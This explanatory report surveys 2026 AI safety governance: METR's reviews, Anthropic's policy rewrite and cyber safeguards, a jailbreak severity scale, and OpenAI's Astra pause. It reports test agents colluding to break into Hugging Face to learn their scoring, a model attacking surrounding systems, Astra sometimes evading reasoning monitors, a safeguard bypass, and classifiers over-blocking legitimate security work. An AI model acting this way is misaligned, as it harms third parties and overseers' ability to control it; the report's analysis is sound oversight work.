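METR had much more access for its next assessment but less freedom to publish what it learned. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published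 the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot verify these judgments because much of the evidence is secret.

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The objection about authority is hard to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties are a fair reason to question its independence,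 but its October criticism shows that they did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome judgement.

Even with more independence, reviewers would struggle to check some risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Biological safeguards are easier to check, as the UK institute's timed attacks showed, but METR's reviews covered misalignment and automated research, not the sections on biological weapons.

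### Do voluntary commitments bind?

Critics see the rewrite as proof that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes burdensome. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among his complaints about Anthropic, saying the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to the policy.

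The timing gives critics some support. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that it was becoming hard to say so with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and the requirement, leaving only a more distant threshold for automated research. Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway, so it did not simply avoid the work. But it changed a rule shortly before the rule was likely to apply, as it had done with its security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4.

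Amodei replied to Calvin that the changes gave Anthropic necessary flexibility, and that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. His examples included the company's strong biological safeguards, its support for SB 53 and its delay of the model Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

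Williams and Freund give a more detailed defence, though they disliked the new policy at first. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its old standard: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and be tempted to understate how much danger its own models added, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because a commitment that a company will not keep misleads people. They also note that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have forced it to stop.

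They concede that the change has drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and reporting that the risk is unacceptable while continuing to sell the model would not have the same effect. People who relied on the old promise also have less reason to trust the next one. I find the preference for honesty persuasive, but it supports the critics' main point. The honest policy contains much less than the old one seemed to promise, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and withdrew its promises about those it expected to be much more expensive.

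Companies have since slowed development both when their policies required it and when they did not. On August 7, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed it had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at that level. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety, although its new policy contained no general promise to do so. Both companies had just had serious incidents with their models, which gave them a strong reason to be careful regardless of their policies.

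### Did other companies follow?

Williams and Freund hoped other companies would copy the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but feared they would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies had frameworks by then, many modelled on Anthropic's. In March 2026, no other leading developer published a structured explanation of why it had decided to go ahead despite the risks.

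Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted some outside scrutiny, but not because of Anthropic's new policy. They joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside their companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. The assessment period began on February 16, eight days before Anthropic published version 3.0. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what SB 53 and the European code require developers to send to officials. The main difference is that Anthropic publishes most of its version, and a rival could do the same without much extra work.

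## Safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattack, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it would not put on general sale, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Six weeks earlier, the company had left cyber operations out of its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. In August, OpenAI slowed work on one of its models for a similar reason. Anthropic had kept selling Claude Opus 4 while it added biological safeguards, but both companies lost time and sales because of cyber risk.

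### A model for selected customers only

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview needed little human guidance to find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, in many cases, to write working code that exploited them. It was also the first leading model to break into outside testers' simulated company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But the network had no active defences. The model also failed on a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

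Under its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic offered the model only to partners, such as organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Small classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block anything, because Anthropic had vetted the partners and wanted defenders to have full use of the model.

A footnote in the same document states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The European code may have influenced the testing, since Anthropic had outside groups examine the model for all four risks that the code requires companies to assess. But Anthropic said it held the model back because of the model's hacking ability.

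### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered flagged requests instead, and the user was notified. Users whose requests were flagged by mistake therefore usually got a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

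Anthropic later explained that the cyber classifiers block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as penetration testing, in which someone imitates an attacker with the owner's permission. They block a large part of lower-risk work too, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, as a "safety margin" to reduce the chance that a dangerous request gets through. Anthropic made this margin wider than for any earlier model. The classifiers are meant to allow benign work, such as fixing known flaws, and they don't cover fraud that involves no malware.

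Before the launch, bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. FAR.AI also found none for Fable 5 in a July comparison. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Its internal report on data retention, which it had marked complete in April, may have contributed to this change.

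Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains the most direct evidence of a shift in effort. In the month before the launch, the company transferred staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Companies have rarely disclosed such shifts. But Anthropic did not give the starting number or name the teams that lost people, so the transfers could have slowed new products, user safety work or something else.

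### The government blocks both models

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

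Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. The results are a company's evidence about its own product, but Anthropic named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the tests.

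Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for testing and research.

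Anthropic says researchers at the government's own testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes the order harder to justify. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, said the administration's record on AI showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reported. The order redirected Anthropic's effort, since the company spent two weeks on the problem and accepted more false refusals, but it is much less clear that the new classifier prevented any harm.

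### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

The trouble in June arose partly because companies and officials had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

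Reviewers score a jailbreak on four factors and add up the points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

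If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the company has no quick way to fix the problem.

Two invented cases illustrate the ranking. In the first, a prompt makes a model explain in rude verse why people should install security updates, and a video of the result gets ten million views. In the second, a researcher privately reports a method that makes the model find many kinds of serious flaws that no other available tool can find.

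| Factor | Rude verse seen by millions | Method reported in private |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because the advice is everywhere | Very high, because it would speed up even experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Moderate, because it takes skilled prompting |
| Discoverability | Not scored | None, because the researcher kept it confidential |
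| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, depending on the total |

The second case deserves the engineers' time, even though the first would embarrass the company far more. Publicity affects the score only when a jailbreak adds some danger and news of it helps attackers learn the method.

The scale compares each jailbreak with the tools that exist when reviewers assess it. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that led to the flaw would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it also lowers a jailbreak's score whenever another company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. OpenAI avoids that problem in biology by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

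Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the draft scale after arguing that the Amazon finding was minor, and the finding would score zero or near zero on these criteria. Amazon's part in drafting the scale makes this somewhat less worrying. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In September OpenAI said it was also working with other companies on a common rating system.

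### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

No customer had requested the break-in, which happened during a test for which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later conclusion that those safeguards would have prevented it. The incident was therefore a failure to contain a model inside the company, and better protection against malicious customers would not have helped. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

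OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and a new monitoring system. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

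OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, or about a sixth of the combined total. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's percentage is about four times Amodei's figure for the biological classifiers on some Claude models, but it covers research and testing inside the company, where the main danger is what the models do on their own.

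### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

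In line with its framework, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The company restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed four days later that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

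OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports progress on both misuse and unauthorised actions. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would attack the systems around it when its task was too hard. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a model that behaves well in a test based on one incident may still fail in a different situation.

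Monitoring also became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Even so, OpenAI extended monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to suit more capable models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). When it released Astra, it was still using the same definition of Critical as on August 7. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use, protects them after release and discloses incidents. That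 is a useful account of current practice, but a framework also has to state what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI was dispersing or cutting this work in the same month as the break-in, which complicates the picture of growing effort.

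### What caused each delay

| Decision | What the company gave up | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | General sales of its best model for nine weeks | Its own judgement about hacking ability |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 19 days of general sales | Government order |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and longer on its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in, then the framework |
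| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber abilities, September | Wider sales of those abilities | The framework, with some commercial and political reasons |

Anthropic's April decision is the hardest to explain. Its framework did not require the restriction, and the government had not yet intervened publicly. The decision had a commercial side, because Anthropic charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as for Fable 5, and the restriction attracted attention. *Behold Mythos!* describes months of headlines about the model's extraordinary abilities before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a general release. Even in June, it planned to limit how subscribers could use Fable 5 until it had enough capacity.

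Anthropic said in April that safeguards that reliably prevented misuse would allow a wider release, and it then moved staff to build them. Its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did largely because it had become more confident in those safeguards. A company that wanted only publicity or time to buy computing power would have had less reason to build them. The safeguards also let Anthropic sell the model to everyone, so it had both safety and commercial reasons to finish them quickly.

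OpenAI has given more than one explanation for its pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training after the incident to make its systems more secure.

OpenAI shut down risky research work immediately after the break-in, before it had the August test results, so the framework's threshold cannot explain that step. On August 7, it added a requirement to monitor all of Astra's work with tools and gave the possible Critical finding as the reason. The framework therefore seems to have added requirements to a response that the break-in had started. OpenAI had also just seen the government force its main rival to withdraw two models, which was another good reason to be careful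 with Astra.

Access for security customers is now a separate product. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable versions in separate access tiers. A company can both charge for such a tier and use it to reassure officials, so restricting access this way is weaker evidence that the company is making a sacrifice than a delay that affects every customer.

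### The cost to defenders

Security researchers object that broad blocking hinders defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It agrees that defenders generally gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly, and it concedes that its safety margin catches many requests it would prefer to allow. The Decoder reports that users had complained about Fable 5's restrictions even before the June order tightened them. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

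The only published figure close to a false-refusal rate is that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch. That figure also covers biology and copying attempts, and it includes requests that Anthropic was right to block. The overall rate could be low even if the safeguards often interrupted security professionals. If one session in 50 involved security work and the classifiers stepped in during half of those, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate but make the model unreliable for security professionals. Anthropic gave no new figure when it tightened the classifier at the end of June.

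The companies have responded with vetted access, which gives known defenders a less restricted model. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 on this basis and planned a programme through which more security organisations could apply for access. On September 1, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again for Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI planned to expand access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme.

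Vetting users works well for large software companies but less well for independent researchers or volunteers who maintain small programs. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and bug-bounty work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to tell who is legitimate. Politics can also limit who gets access, since American organisations regained Mythos 5 before foreign partners did. Vetting does not help once someone else obtains the access key, as Anthropic found when contractors used a stolen key to reach a more capable model.

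### Headlines and expected harm

Cyberattacks draw press coverage and also do a lot of damage, so cyber risk does not fit neatly into the suspected mismatch between embarrassing harms and rare catastrophes. Few people want to start an epidemic, but many criminals can make money from hacking, which is why Anthropic expects determined attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. Some harm is therefore much more likely than in biology. Most cyberattacks cost money and do damage that can be repaired, although one that disabled hospitals or a power grid could kill people.

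To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents overall, a company also has to subtract the harm that defenders would have prevented with the same model if the safeguard hadn't kept them out. Suppose hackers would use an unrestricted model to cause an extra $2 billion of damage a year, and defenders would use it to prevent $3 billion. If vetted access stops 90% of the extra damage but keeps out some defenders, its net benefit is $1.8 billion a year minus the damage those defenders would have prevented.

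| Policy (all figures invented) | Extra damage | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | $2 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Nobody has access | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vetted access that keeps two-thirds of the defensive benefit | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Vetted access that keeps one-third of the defensive benefit | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |

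On these numbers, vetted access is the best policy if it reaches most of the defenders who matter, but worse than open access if it doesn't. Enrolling more defenders could therefore reduce harm as much as a better classifier would. Enrollment is also urgent because defenders need to repair flaws before open-weight models catch up in hacking ability, which the UK institute found happens within months.

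The events of 2026 suggest that companies are right to take cyber risk seriously but do not always focus on the most harmful part. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in how OpenAI contained its agents, so the expensive monitoring that followed addressed a demonstrated danger. In June, by contrast, Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop Fable 5 from doing something that much weaker models could already do, which caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers.
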